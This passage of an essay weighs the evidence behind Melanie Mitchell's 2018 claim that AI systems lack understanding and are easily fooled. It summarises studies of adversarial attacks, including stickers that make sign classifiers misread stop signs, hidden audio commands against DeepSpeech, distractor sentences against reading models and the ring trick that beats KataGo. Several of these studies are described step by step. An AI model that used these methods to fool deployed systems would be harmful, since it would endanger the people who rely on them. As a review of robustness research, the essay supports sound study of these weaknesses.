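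The elephant example comes from *The Elephant in the Room* (Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos, 2018), which studied object detectors, systems that draw a box around each object in a picture and name it. The researchers cut an elephant out of one photograph and pasted it into a living room at a series of positions. At many positions the detector missed the elephant, and at one it labelled the elephant a chair. With the elephant in the picture, the detector also missed a cup and a book it had found before, and changed a chair's label to "couch".

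Mitchell describes this fairly, though the elephant did not have to be in the corner. She does not say how often it happened, and it was a good deal rarer than her op-ed's wording suggests. Rosenfeld and colleagues took 29 pictures, moved a pasted object across each in steps of five pixels, and compared the boxes around the original objects before and after. They counted a position as disturbed if the average overlap between old and new boxes fell below half. By that standard, the pasted object disturbed the detection of other objects at 20.6 per cent of positions. But at many positions it also covered something up, which is an ordinary reason to miss an object. Where it covered nothing, the figure was 4.5 per cent. (A much stricter standard, which requires the boxes to match almost exactly, gives 22.4 per cent.)

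The fact that the elephant was out of place may not have mattered much either. Similar errors appeared when the team copied an object to another spot in its own picture. For example, a detector labelled the foot of a copied cow a "remote" when it was near a television. The team thought the main cause was probably interference from surrounding pixels. In one picture, a detector labelled a partly hidden cat a zebra. Blanking everything outside the cat's box didn't change the label, but when the team also blanked the pixels inside the box that weren't part of the cat, the label changed to "cat". Filling the area outside the box with random noise then changed it to "dog". The team also suggested other causes, including the unnatural edges that pasting leaves.

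Mitchell claims that programs with "superhuman" skill at a video or board game are "completely lost" when someone changes the background colour or moves the paddle. Neither of the two studies she cites for this claim shows quite that.

The paddle example comes from *Schema Networks* (2017), by Kansky, Silver and colleagues at the company Vicarious AI. They trained a program to play Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. The program used A3C, a leading method of deep reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from the score. They then moved the paddle up by a few pixels and tested the program without further training. It averaged 0.60 points, while the company's own program, which learns cause-and-effect rules about the objects on the screen, averaged 41.42. With a wall in the middle of the screen, the A3C program scored 9.55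 and the company's program scored 35.22.

That looks like complete failure, but Kansky and colleagues did not report A3C's score on the ordinary game, so we can't tell how far its score fell or whether it had ever been superhuman. A3C had trained for only 200,000 frames, and its scores with the moved paddle varied widely, with a standard deviation of 20 points.

Another of their tests avoids part of this problem because both programs trained until they stopped improving. Hitting a brick gained or lost a point depending on its colour. The two kinds were mixed at random in training but separated in the test, with the good bricks on one side and the bad ones on the other. A player who had worked out the colours would aim for the good side, but A3C showed no preference and averaged −3.80, against 5.77 for the company's program.

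The background colour example comes from *Progressive Neural Networks*, by Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016). They altered the game Pong in ways that included turning the background black or white, flipping the screen and adding noise. They were testing whether learning one game helps a network learn another, so they always trained it on the altered game before scoring it. They never measured how well a trained network plays on a new background without further training.

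Their results are mixed. They compared each network's scores during training with those of a network that learned the altered game from scratch. When they retrained only the output layer, the networks averaged 35 per cent of that baseline, and most failed to learn the new game. When they retrained every layer, the average was 181 per cent, so experience of the original game helped considerably when the whole network could change. Neither study tested a board game. Mitchell's claim may well have been true of the programs of the time, but these two references only partly support it.

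### Failures made on purpose

The op-ed lists two more studies as examples of ordinary unreliability, although in both of them the researchers were attacking the systems. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested programs that answer questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. They added a sentence to the end of each paragraph that resembled the question but did not answer it. They built the sentence in four steps:

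1. Change some words of the question. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. Choose a fake answer of the right type, in this case "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement, here that the NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution.
4. Pay people to correct the grammar and discard any sentence that could really answer the question. Then try the remaining versions, of which there are at most five, and keep the one that does the most harm.

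They tried this on sixteen published models and scored each answer out of 100 by how well its words matched the correct answer. The average fell from 75.4 to 36.4. When they added one of the approved sentences at random, without first testing it on the model, the average still fell to about 47.

This study also tested people on the same material, which makes it the most convincing of the nine. People's score fell from 92.6 to 89.2 with the random sentence. It fell to 79.5 with the most harmful one, but much of that drop came from ordinary slips, which are bound to appear when only the worst of several attempts counts. When the four main models went wrong, they took their answer from the added sentence 96.6 per cent of the time, compared with 27.3 per cent for people.

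Mitchell calls the added text "short, irrelevant snippets". The sentences are irrelevant to the answer, but Jia and Liang designed them to look relevant, and they might mislead a hurried reader. Her wording better fits another of their tests, in which a search program assembled ten common words into gibberish and the average score for four models fell from 75.7 to 46.1.

Jia and Liang also tried to fix the weakness by training one model on paragraphs with such sentences added. Its score under attack rose from 34.8 to 70.4, but fell to 39.2 when they moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers. The model seemed to have learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers, which is another case of shortcut learning.

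Mitchell cites *Unravelling Robustness of Deep Learning based Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) on noise in pictures of faces. In it, Goswami, Ratha and colleagues tested how well four deep networks and one commercial program could decide whether two photographs show the same person. They set each system to accept 1 per cent of false matches. At that setting, one of the networks, VGG-Face, accepted 54.3 per cent of true matches on one collection of photographs. After the team added noise to half the photographs, it accepted 1.3 per cent. Drawing thin black lines across the pictures lowered the rate nearly as much.

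That was the worst case. On a second collection, VGG-Face fell from 78.4 to 45.0 per cent, and the most robust network fell only from 89.1 to 83.4. "Small amounts of noise" also understates the change. Goswami and colleagues flipped the highest-value bits in some of the pixels, and in an ordinary image with 256 levels of brightness, flipping the top bit moves a pixel by 128 levels. The change is plainly visible, although a person can still recognise the face.

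The remaining three studies are the ones Mitchell found more worrying, in which an attacker calculates exactly the change that will cause an error. All three rest on the same idea. Let x be the original input, δ the change to it, f the network and t the wrong answer that the attacker wants. The attacker looks for the δ that makes this sum as small as possible:

size(δ) + c × loss(f(x + δ), t)

The loss is large when the network's output is far from t, and the constant c sets the importance of success relative to keeping the change small. Anyone who has the network's weights can compute how to adjust δ at each step, much as engineers adjust weights in training.

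In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that a change too small to see could alter a network's classification of a picture. The altered pictures often fooled other networks too, even ones with a different number of layers or different training data. An attacker might therefore be able to make such pictures using one network and use them against another. Researchers are still studying the effect, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

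Mitchell reports this correctly for objects. Her sentence also mentions faces, for which Goswami and colleagues are the better reference. They tested VGG-Face against two calculated attacks as well as the noise, and found that the attacks reduced its accuracy by about as much as the simple distortions did.

### The stop sign and the hidden command

The op-ed's two most memorable examples both differ from what the researchers did. In one, a self-driving car mistakes a stop sign for a yield sign. In the other, a piece of music gives Siri or Alexa a secret command.

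Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, wanted an attack that would work on a real object. A camera may not pick up an invisible change, so they searched for a visible pattern that would cause the error on average over many photographs, taken from different distances and angles. They restricted the pattern to a few patches on the sign and to colours a printer can produce, and shaped it to look like graffiti, which drivers are used to ignoring.

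The researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from fifteen combinations of distance and angle. Their first network classified it as a "Speed Limit 45" sign in all fifteen photographs. Then they fixed a smartphone to a car, drove towards the sign at up to 20 miles an hour and took every tenth frame of the video. The attack succeeded in 84.8 per cent of the frames. The attack on a second network, trained mostly on German signs, made it classify the stop sign as "Speed Limit 80" in twelve of the fifteen photographs and 87.5 per cent of the frames.

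The classifier misread the stop sign as a speed limit sign, not a yield sign. "Yield" was its top answer in just one photograph, from a less successful version of the attack that used stickers spelling out words. Mitchell's slip doesn't make her case look stronger, since a car that detected a speed limit sign would be less likely to slow down than one that detected a yield sign.

Her reference to "a self-driving car's vision system" matters more. Eykholt and colleagues built both networks themselves, and the car only carried the phone. They had full access to the networks' weights, and they cropped each picture by hand so that it showed just the sign. When they cropped less precisely, the attack produced the intended wrong answer 70 per cent of the time against one network and 60 per cent against the other. (The networks gave some wrong answer at least 90 per cent of the time, which could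 be dangerous enough.)

A car also has to find the sign in the scene before it can classify it, and researchers disputed whether the stickers would still work with that step included. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) recounts that another team showed these stop signs did not fool the best detectors of the time. Eykholt and colleagues replied that their paper did not cover detectors and that they had since extended the method to attack one. The study had not fooled a self-driving car, though there was good reason to worry about such cars by the time of the op-ed.

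The audio example comes from Carlini and Wagner's *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018). They attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a network that turns speech into text. They chose ten wrong transcriptions for each of 100 recordings and, in every case, managed to alter the recording so that the network produced exactly those words. The added sound was on average 31 decibels quieter than the recording, roughly the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. The attack also worked on five-second clips of classical music, but the added sound had to be louder, about 20 decibels below the music.

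Carlini and Wagner did not try their attack on Siri or Alexa, and mention Apple's and Amazon's assistants only as examples of where people use speech recognition. They again had full access to the network, and they gave it the sound file directly. When they played the sound through a loudspeaker and recorded it with a microphone, the attack stopped working. They write that it therefore poses "a limited real-world threat", though they expected later researchers to overcome this.

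Mitchell's example is still not far-fetched. Carlini and Wagner point out that researchers, including themselves, had already developed hidden commands that worked on speech recognisers when played through a loudspeaker. Those attacks created new sounds, some of which people could not hear, instead of altering existing music. The op-ed in effect combines two lines of research, one that hid commands in existing music and another that made commands work through a loudspeaker.

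### Laboratory systems and products in use

Mitchell writes that hackers could do these things "in principle", which covers attacks of very different difficulty. An attack that requires the network's weights is much harder to carry out on a company's product than one that requires only a photograph and some noise. The nine studies differ considerably in what an attacker would need.

| Study | What the researchers tested | Did the failure depend on access to the weights? | Any product in use? |
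|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Dietterich | Published image classifiers | No | No |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues | Published object detectors | No | A couple of pictures on a Google service |
| Kansky and colleagues | Game players they had trained | No | No |
| Rusu and colleagues | Game players they had trained | No | No |
| Jia and Liang | Sixteen published reading models | No | No |
| Goswami and colleagues | Four face networks and a commercial program | Not for noise or lines | The commercial program |
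| *Intriguing properties of neural networks* | Image classifiers | Yes, but the altered pictures often fooled other networks | No |
| Eykholt and colleagues | Mainly two sign classifiers they had built | Yes | No |
| Carlini and Wagner | Mozilla's DeepSpeech | Yes | No |

The evidence about products is thin. In what they call a preliminary experiment, Rosenfeld and colleagues uploaded a couple of their pictures to the website of Google's Vision service, which can read text in images. Moving a pasted keyboard changed the service's reading of a sign some distance away, from "dog bi" to "La Cop". The commercial face program did not use deep learning, so its failures are weak evidence about the systems the op-ed discusses. Hendrycks and Dietterich mention another team that had made Google's service fail by adding noise, but Mitchell does not cite that work. Her own examples, the "bear headed"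 man and the pig in the *stylo*, did come from products that millions of people used, but they are two sentences she happened to choose.

She also writes that researchers had demonstrated attacks in nearly every area where AI is applied, including medical imaging, though she gives no reference for that example.

### How well the evidence supported her

Mitchell claimed that the best AI programs "can be unreliable" in situations that differ even slightly from their training. This was well supported for the AI of 2018. Separate teams had found such failures in more than thirty systems that classified pictures, detected objects, matched faces, answered questions, played games or transcribed speech. Producing many of these failures took no special skill.

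The studies could not show how often such failures would happen in ordinary use, because most of the researchers chose inputs they expected to cause trouble. That is a good way to find weaknesses but not to estimate how common they are. A network that misclassifies 71 per cent of noisy photographs may be adequate for someone whose photographs are rarely noisy. A company would have needed records from its own cameras and customers to estimate how often the network would fail. The op-ed's fears that an airport system would confuse a passenger with a criminal, or that a car would miss a pedestrian, were reasonable, but none of the nine studies measured either risk.

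Mitchell also claimed that the systems fail in "decidedly unhuman-like ways". Jia and Liang showed this directly by testing people on the same paragraphs. For most of the picture experiments, readers can judge the examples for themselves. Judging by eye is good enough for an invisible change or a pasted elephant, but less reliable for a photograph with the heaviest noise.

Mitchell's focus on deep learning is harder to defend, because simpler methods failed too. One of the sixteen reading models was a logistic regression, a much older technique, and its score fell from 50.4 to 23.2. The commercial face program's acceptance of true matches fell from 40.3 to 19.1 per cent with noise, and to zero when Goswami and colleagues covered the eyes. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Ian Goodfellow and colleagues note that shallow models are also open to calculated attacks,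 a weakness people had often thought was specific to deep networks. These failures don't contradict Mitchell's argument about understanding, since nobody supposes that a logistic regression understands what it reads.

Mitchell was right that deliberate attacks were possible, but calling them "undetectable" goes too far, because a program can sometimes detect a change that a person may not notice. Goswami and colleagues detected distorted faces with high accuracy by checking for abnormal activity inside the network. But Hendrycks and Dietterich observed that new attacks had quickly defeated new defences against calculated attacks, so nobody in 2018 could have promised lasting protection.

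The papers Mitchell cited differ most on the remedy. She wanted the field to step back from ever bigger networks, and Kansky and colleagues offer some support for this. Their program, built around objects and causes, handled changes that A3C could not. It had a large advantage because they gave it a list of the objects on the screen, but A3C still averaged only 11.10 points with the moved paddle when they gave it the same information. However, Breakout is very simple, with fixed rules and nothing hidden.

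The study by Hendrycks and Dietterich that Mitchell cites for the brittleness of deep learning also gave a reason to keep building bigger networks. Replacing a network with a larger one of the same design usually improved performance on damaged pictures. The average error on these pictures fell from 68.2 to 62.2 per cent of AlexNet's in one such pair, and from 73.4 to 66.4 per cent in another. Hendrycks and Dietterich suggested that even larger networks might be more robust still.

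## Is lack of understanding what makes AI brittle and easy to fool?

In the op-ed, Mitchell blames the failures of AI systems on their lack of understanding, which "renders these programs susceptible to unexpected errors and undetectable attacks". The attack studies she cited documented the failures, but few investigated the causes.

If Mitchell is right, systems that understand more should be harder to fool, and people should be the hardest to fool. Engineers should also be unable to make a system robust by methods that don't improve its understanding. To test these predictions without bringing back the circularity objection, we need evidence of understanding other than robustness.

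Researchers have also proposed explanations that don't use the word "understanding". The best-known ones involve the arithmetic of large inputs, image patterns that people can't see, and shortcuts in the training data.

### How tiny changes add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because their responses to small input changes are too simple and close to linear. When researchers first discovered these examples, some suspected nearly the opposite, that the networks' responses were too irregular.

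A linear classifier works like a single unit of a neural network, adding up its weighted inputs. For example, one that looks for pandas in pictures 100 pixels square would take in 10,000 brightness values between 0 and 1. Its weights might all be either +0.02 or −0.02, and it might answer "panda" if the total is above zero. An attacker could then change every pixel by 0.01, which nobody would notice. If she lowers the pixels with positive weights and raises those with negative weights, each change takes 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 off the total. All 10,000 changes take off 10,000 × 0.0002 = 2, so a picture that scored +1 now scores −1.

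Suppose she tosses a coin for each pixel to decide whether to raise or lower it. Most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically moves by only √10,000 × 0.0002 = 0.02, which is a hundred times less. This is why a program can withstand random specks and still fail when someone chooses the direction of each change. The worst possible shift is n × m × ε for n inputs, weights of average size m and changes of size ε, so it grows with the number of pixels even if the change to each pixel stays the same size.

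Deep networks aren't linear overall, but engineers build them from units that behave linearly over wide ranges, because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected the same trick to work on them. Their attack moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction increases the network's error. One network that read handwritten digits got 89.4 per cent of the altered digits wrong, and its average confidence in those wrong answers was 97.6 per cent. A logistic regression that told 3s from 7s with 1.6 per cent errors got 99 per cent of the altered ones wrong. (The changes in these tests were visible, but people can still read the digits easily.)

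This calculation doesn't depend on whether the program understands pandas. Reducing its inputs from 10,000 to 10 would make it a thousand times less sensitive to the attack without improving its understanding.

The arithmetic doesn't explain why the changed answer is an *error*, though. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, compares a linear program's weights with those of the true rule, which always gives the right answer. If the weights point in the same direction, the change that lowers the program's score fastest also moves the picture fastest towards really being something else. If they point in very different directions, an attacker can push the picture over the program's boundary while barely moving it towards the true rule's boundary. So tiny changes cause errors only because the program has learned a rule that differs from the right one.

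Goodfellow and colleagues offered a rival to Mitchell's explanation, but they also came close to agreeing with her. They wrote that such classifiers "are not learning the true underlying concepts" and compared them to a Potemkin village, a comparison that researchers applied to language models a decade later.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) give geometry a larger role in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. For a simple artificial dataset, they proved that a classifier's overall error rate limits how far the average example can be from the nearest misclassified one. The limit holds for any model, so on that dataset even a classifier that understood the problem very well would be vulnerable if it made occasional mistakes. It is much less clear how far this result applies to photographs.

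### Patterns that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that a network learns the wrong rule because that rule is a good one by the standard the engineers set. They define a feature as anything about a picture that a program can turn into a number, such as how furry it looks. Let y be +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and let f(x) be the feature's value for picture x. The feature is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average, since its sign then tends to match the label. It is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker has made the most damaging permitted change to every picture. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, robust or not, so a faint pattern in the pixels is as good as a tail or ears if it predicts the label equally well.

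To show that networks really do use such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nearly every label looks wrong:

1. Take a photograph, say of a dog, and pick a label at random, say "cat".
2. Alter the pixels slightly until an ordinary network classifies the photograph as a cat. A person still sees a dog.
3. Label the altered photograph "cat", and treat every other training picture in the same way.
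4. Train a new network on this collection, then test it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

A network trained on mislabelled pictures should do little better than guessing if it can learn only from what people see. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, guessing gets 10 per cent right and ordinary training got 95.3 per cent. The network trained on the mislabelled pictures got 63.3 per cent. In a harsher version, all the dogs were given the same wrong label, and likewise for every other class, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The network trained on those pictures still got 43.7 per cent.

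The tiny changes must therefore have carried information about what cats look like. This also helps explain why an attack computed on one network often fools another, since both have probably learned the same faint patterns from similar pictures. Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples "a fundamentally human phenomenon", because people decide that two pictures are alike and that a network should treat them alike.

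Mitchell could accept all of this and call these patterns the "shallow features" she complained about. But "shallow" suggests a coincidence, and these patterns also predict the right answer for photographs the network has never seen. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) raises the question of whether they are real aspects of the world that people miss, perhaps because our eyes aren't sharp enough. If so, the network has learned something about cats that we haven't. A car that misreads a stop sign is still wrong, though, because a stop sign means what people take it to mean.

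Ilyas and colleagues don't claim that every adversarial example works this way. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates out "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular network's weights and don't directly use predictive patterns. So even invisible changes to pictures probably fool networks for more than one reason.

### Mitchell's own experiment

In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) later asked whether the invisible patterns are accidents of the dataset that have nothing to do with the object, or small parts of the things people recognise, such as the texture of a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

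The team trained networks on mislabelled pictures, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, so that the networks learned mainly from non-robust features. To make test pictures that contained only robust features, they started with a robust network, one trained to resist attacks. For each test picture, they took an ordinary photograph and adjusted the pixels of another, randomly chosen one until the robust network's last internal layer responded almost the same way to both. Any useful features in the new picture had to be ones that the robust network used.

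If the faint patterns had nothing to do with the visible ones, a network trained on the faint patterns should have done no better than guessing. It got 21 to 23 per cent of the CIFAR-10 pictures right, against 10 per cent for guessing, and 24 to 31 per cent of pictures from nine classes of animal, against 11 per cent for guessing. In the harsher version, the visible features point to the wrong answer, so the network should do worse than guessing if the two kinds of pattern were unrelated. It got 11 to 14 per cent right on CIFAR-10 and 22 to 24 per cent on the animals. The margins on CIFAR-10 are small, but Springer and colleagues conclude that at least some of the faint patterns belong to the same things that people see.

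They also found that an attack computed on a slightly robust network was much better at making other networks give a chosen wrong answer. This fits the same account, since robust features seem to be the ones that different networks share.

This changes the op-ed's claim more than it may seem to. In 2018 Mitchell contrasted shallow features with understanding, as if the programs used the wrong features. By 2021 she and her co-authors had evidence that the programs use some of the right features, but in pieces small enough for an attacker to alter unnoticed. They suggest this happens because networks learn simple patterns more easily than complex ones, and once simple patterns have reduced the error, training does little to make the networks learn anything else. This is consistent with the view that a network that responds to whiskers lacks the concept of a cat, but the explanation is about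 features and training, and adding that the network doesn't understand cats would not improve it.

### Rulers, cows and hospital tokens

Many misleading features are visible. In The Yale Review, Mitchell describes a network, reported in 2018, that classified skin lesions as benign or malignant with high accuracy. It was more likely to label a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler, because rulers appeared more often in the training pictures of malignant lesions. The people who trained it didn't notice this at first.

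Such pictures contain other things besides rulers that could mislead a network. According to *Multi-Class CNN for Classification of Multispectral and Autofluorescence Skin Lesion Clinical Images*, a widely used archive also contains coloured markers, gel bubbles, black frames and signs drawn by doctors. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* reports that another network rated several benign moles as more serious when there were pen markings on the skin beside them.

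Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a rule that works on the training examples and on new examples of the same kind, but fails when conditions change. An overfitted rule works only on the training examples, while the intended rule works in all three cases. The researchers trained a simple network on pictures in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to classify them by location rather than shape. Location and shape distinguished stars from moons equally well in the training pictures, so nothing in them indicated that shape was the intended feature.

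The same thing happens with real photographs, such as the cow on the beach, and with medical scans. One network appeared to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital each scan came from, for example by a metal token visible in the image, and used that hospital's rate of pneumonia to predict whether the patient had it.

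Mitchell's explanation fits this case best. A ruler next to a mole is evidence of danger, because it suggests that a doctor thought the mole was worth measuring. But the network is meant to provide an independent assessment, so repeating the doctor's suspicion is useless. Recognizing this requires knowing what rulers and doctors are for, as with Rota's example of the key. A trainee with this knowledge would ignore the ruler without being told.

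Even so, lack of understanding isn't the only cause. If an engineer crops the rulers out of the pictures, that mistake will disappear, although the network knows no more about rulers than before. A different design would also have removed the shortcut in Geirhos and colleagues' example of stars and moons. They mention that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters all over a picture, could not have learned where the shapes were.

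Animals and people take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to run a maze by distinguishing subtle colours, even though rats see colour poorly, but were actually smelling the paint. On a multiple-choice history exam, a student who has memorised a chapter may beat one who has tried to understand it, and may be capable of understanding history if the exam required it. Whether a learner takes a shortcut therefore depends on what the training and the test reward as well as on what the learner can understand.

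### Can engineers make networks robust without understanding?

Mitchell's explanation implies that engineers can't fully protect AI from being fooled without giving it understanding. The most direct test is adversarial training, in which engineers repeatedly attack the current version of a network and train it to classify the attacked examples correctly. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this, the error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86 to 90 per cent. The adversarially trained network still made its remaining mistakes with an average confidence of 81.4 per cent.

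Ilyas and colleagues used an even simpler method. They rebuilt the training pictures so that, as far as possible, only the features used by a robust network remained useful. Ordinary training on those pictures then produced a considerably more robust network. This method gave the network less information, so it seems unlikely to have improved the network's understanding.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared how well people and neural networks identified photographs covered by geometric patterns of varying opacity. A network with a standard design came close to human performance after extra training on such patterns, and so did a network that had learned without human labels. People still did better at every opacity. When the patterns were highly opaque, even the best networks misidentified about 13 per cent of the pictures that people identified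 correctly.

*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained networks with recordings from two areas of the visual cortex in macaque monkeys. The networks resembled one another closely, but their similarity to the monkeys' brains was low. This is some evidence against a version of the idea that adversarial training makes networks see more as we do, so that robustness and something like understanding grow together. The title of *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) suggests a similar conclusion.

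Another result points in the opposite direction. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) examined attacks on an unusually robust image classifier. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255, which researchers normally assume is too little to change what people see in the picture. But when an attack did fool the classifier, it quite often affected people in the same way, which makes the mistake hard to call a machine error. Both the classifier and most of the people labelled one altered picture of a house as a road, and people consistently saw an altered picture of the sea as a mountain.

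So a network can become more robust with or without becoming more like us. This counts against the claim that every kind of robustness requires humanlike understanding. It doesn't rule out the weaker claim that broad robustness requires it, because each method protected mainly against the kind of change it was designed for, while people cope with many kinds without special training.

### Small changes sway people too

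The other prediction was that people, who understand pictures, should be the hardest to fool. For a long time researchers assumed that adversarial changes to images had no effect on people at all. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption.

People nearly always name an altered picture correctly, so asking them what it shows wouldn't reveal whether the changes affect them. The researchers instead showed people two altered versions of the same picture, with no time limit. For example, both might show an omelette, one altered to push networks towards "cat" and the other towards some other class. The researchers then asked which looked more like a cat. If the changes had no effect on people, the answers would split evenly.

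Across three experiments, each with nearly 400 participants, people's choices were biased in the same direction as the networks', and the bias grew as the changes to the images got larger. It was detectable even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels out of 255. At that level, in the experiment with two different target classes, people chose the expected picture 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A network that had not been used to create the changes chose it 85.3 per cent of the time.

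An earlier study, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, used other kinds of images and found that people's agreement with networks was weak, and fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled for things like the choice of answers on offer. Veerabadran and colleagues used subtler changes and tried to rule out simpler explanations, such as one picture looking more distorted, and the effect they found is probably real but tiny.

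The experiment shows that understanding doesn't make people immune to being fooled. The participants knew they were looking at an omelette, and the alterations still nudged their choice. But Mitchell's prediction was about who is harder to fool, and the gap between 52 and 85.3 per cent strongly supports it.

Veerabadran and colleagues suggest four differences between people and neural networks that might produce the gap: people learn from much richer experience, use their eyes for many purposes besides naming things, represent scenes as solid objects in space, and have brains with many feedback connections. They cite studies in which networks became more robust when engineers gave them something similar. The first three differences sound rather like parts of what Mitchell means by understanding, but feedback connections don't. An engineer could also add any of the four separately and measure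 how much it helped.

### The Go programs that lost to amateurs' tricks

Games are a good test of whether skill makes a system robust, because programs can play them far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an opponent against a fixed copy of KataGo, and the opponent learned only from its own moves. It won 97.3 per cent of a thousand games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. It won 72 per cent of a smaller set of games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home equipment.

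The opponent played Go so badly that amateurs beat it, but it defeated KataGo by exploiting one mistake. In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by filling every empty point next to it. The opponent lured KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group, then slowly surrounded it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. One member of the team, an expert player, learned the method from the game records and used it without a computer to win more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

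KataGo's developers began including such positions in its training in December 2022. By the following May, a new version had won all fifty of its test games against the original opponent. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further, and it won 47 per cent of its games with a slightly different ring.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own training on ring positions. A new opponent still won 56 per cent of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Another opponent beat a slightly older version with a trick that did not involve rings. The second defence was nine rounds in which the attacker and KataGo took turns training against each other. The final KataGo, searching the same number of positions per move, lost 42 per cent of its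 games to the last attacker. The third was to replace KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, the kind of network used in language models. This version lost 78 per cent of its games to a retrained attacker.

The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker won 81 per cent of games against the nine-round KataGo when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when it searched 4,096. But most of the successful attacks were variations of the old one. In a comment on *Beyond the Board Exploring AI Robustness Through Go*, KataGo's developer pointed out that the attack on the transformer and another with a separate name both still targeted a ring-shaped group.

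Shortcut learning comes closest to explaining this weakness. Many tiny changes adding up can't explain it, because nobody can move a Go stone by a hundredth of a point, and invisible patterns can't either, because the ring is in plain view. KataGo learned by playing itself, and presumably acquired a way of judging whether a group is safe that worked for the positions its own games produced. Its developer suspected that the convolutional network checked only local areas of the board, but the transformer's defeat makes this unlikely to be the main cause. Tseng and colleagues now think self-play is a likely cause, because a program that plays against itself never faces a strategy it would find strange.

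KataGo is the strongest case for Mitchell's argument. People can explain the ring to a beginner, who will then recognise it in any size or position. KataGo trained on many examples and learned to handle those, but a slightly different ring fooled it again. Mitchell called the ability to adapt a concept to new situations a core part of understanding, and KataGo evidently couldn't do this with the ring. The case also supports her view that superhuman scores don't show humanlike understanding.

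Yet KataGo beats every professional who plays normally, so "KataGo doesn't understand Go" is a poor summary. When Wang and colleagues changed a single stone so that a ring was no longer closed, a few parts of one layer of the network responded very differently, while earlier layers showed no such difference. Training on ring positions altered the same parts. This doesn't fully explain the mistake, but it is a more exact account because it shows where in the network to look for the fault.

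### A cause, a summary or another name for the failures?

If understanding includes coping with unfamiliar inputs by definition, the objection that Mitchell's claim is circular holds. Her claim is more interesting if understanding means something separate, such as knowing what rulers are for.

Lack of understanding alone does not make a system brittle. A combination lock understands nothing about numbers, yet nobody can fool it with a nearly correct code. It is reliable because its designers knew every input it would receive. The designers of a network that reads road signs or skin lesions can't anticipate every input, so the network needs either understanding or something that serves the same purpose. Lack of understanding makes a system brittle only when the task is open-ended and the training process rewards whatever happens to work.

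How much each cause contributes also varies from case to case. Knowing more about the world would probably have stopped the skin-lesion network from relying on rulers. It is much less obvious that such knowledge would protect a network from thousands of tiny changes to its input, computed from its own weights, and adversarial training reduces that weakness without supplying any such knowledge. "Lack of understanding" is therefore best read as a summary of several causes that have something in common. The description is accurate and a good reason for caution, but researchers still have to find the specific cause of each failure.

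Unlike the separate explanations, the summary leads us to expect that a repair for one failure won't carry over to the next, because a system that never grasped the general point has to learn each variation separately. This prediction can be tested, and it mostly held for the systems discussed here. A small variation on the original trick fooled Jia and Liang's retrained reading program. KataGo still lost to another ring after nine rounds of defence.

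That is a good reason to distrust a system that has only had its known faults patched, but a weaker one for the field to return to studying cognition, as Mitchell recommended. Broader experience or more varied opponents might also teach a network the general point. Her cautious wording in 2020, "may underlie", fits this evidence better than the unqualified "renders" in the op-ed.

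## Have larger models overcome the barrier?

In 2018 Mitchell thought that getting past the barrier of meaning would "likely" require the field to step back from ever bigger networks and data collections. She was also "certain" that two forecasts of human-level AI, one of them for the mid-2020s, would fail. Companies instead built far bigger networks, trained them on far more data, and got systems that surprised almost everyone, including her.

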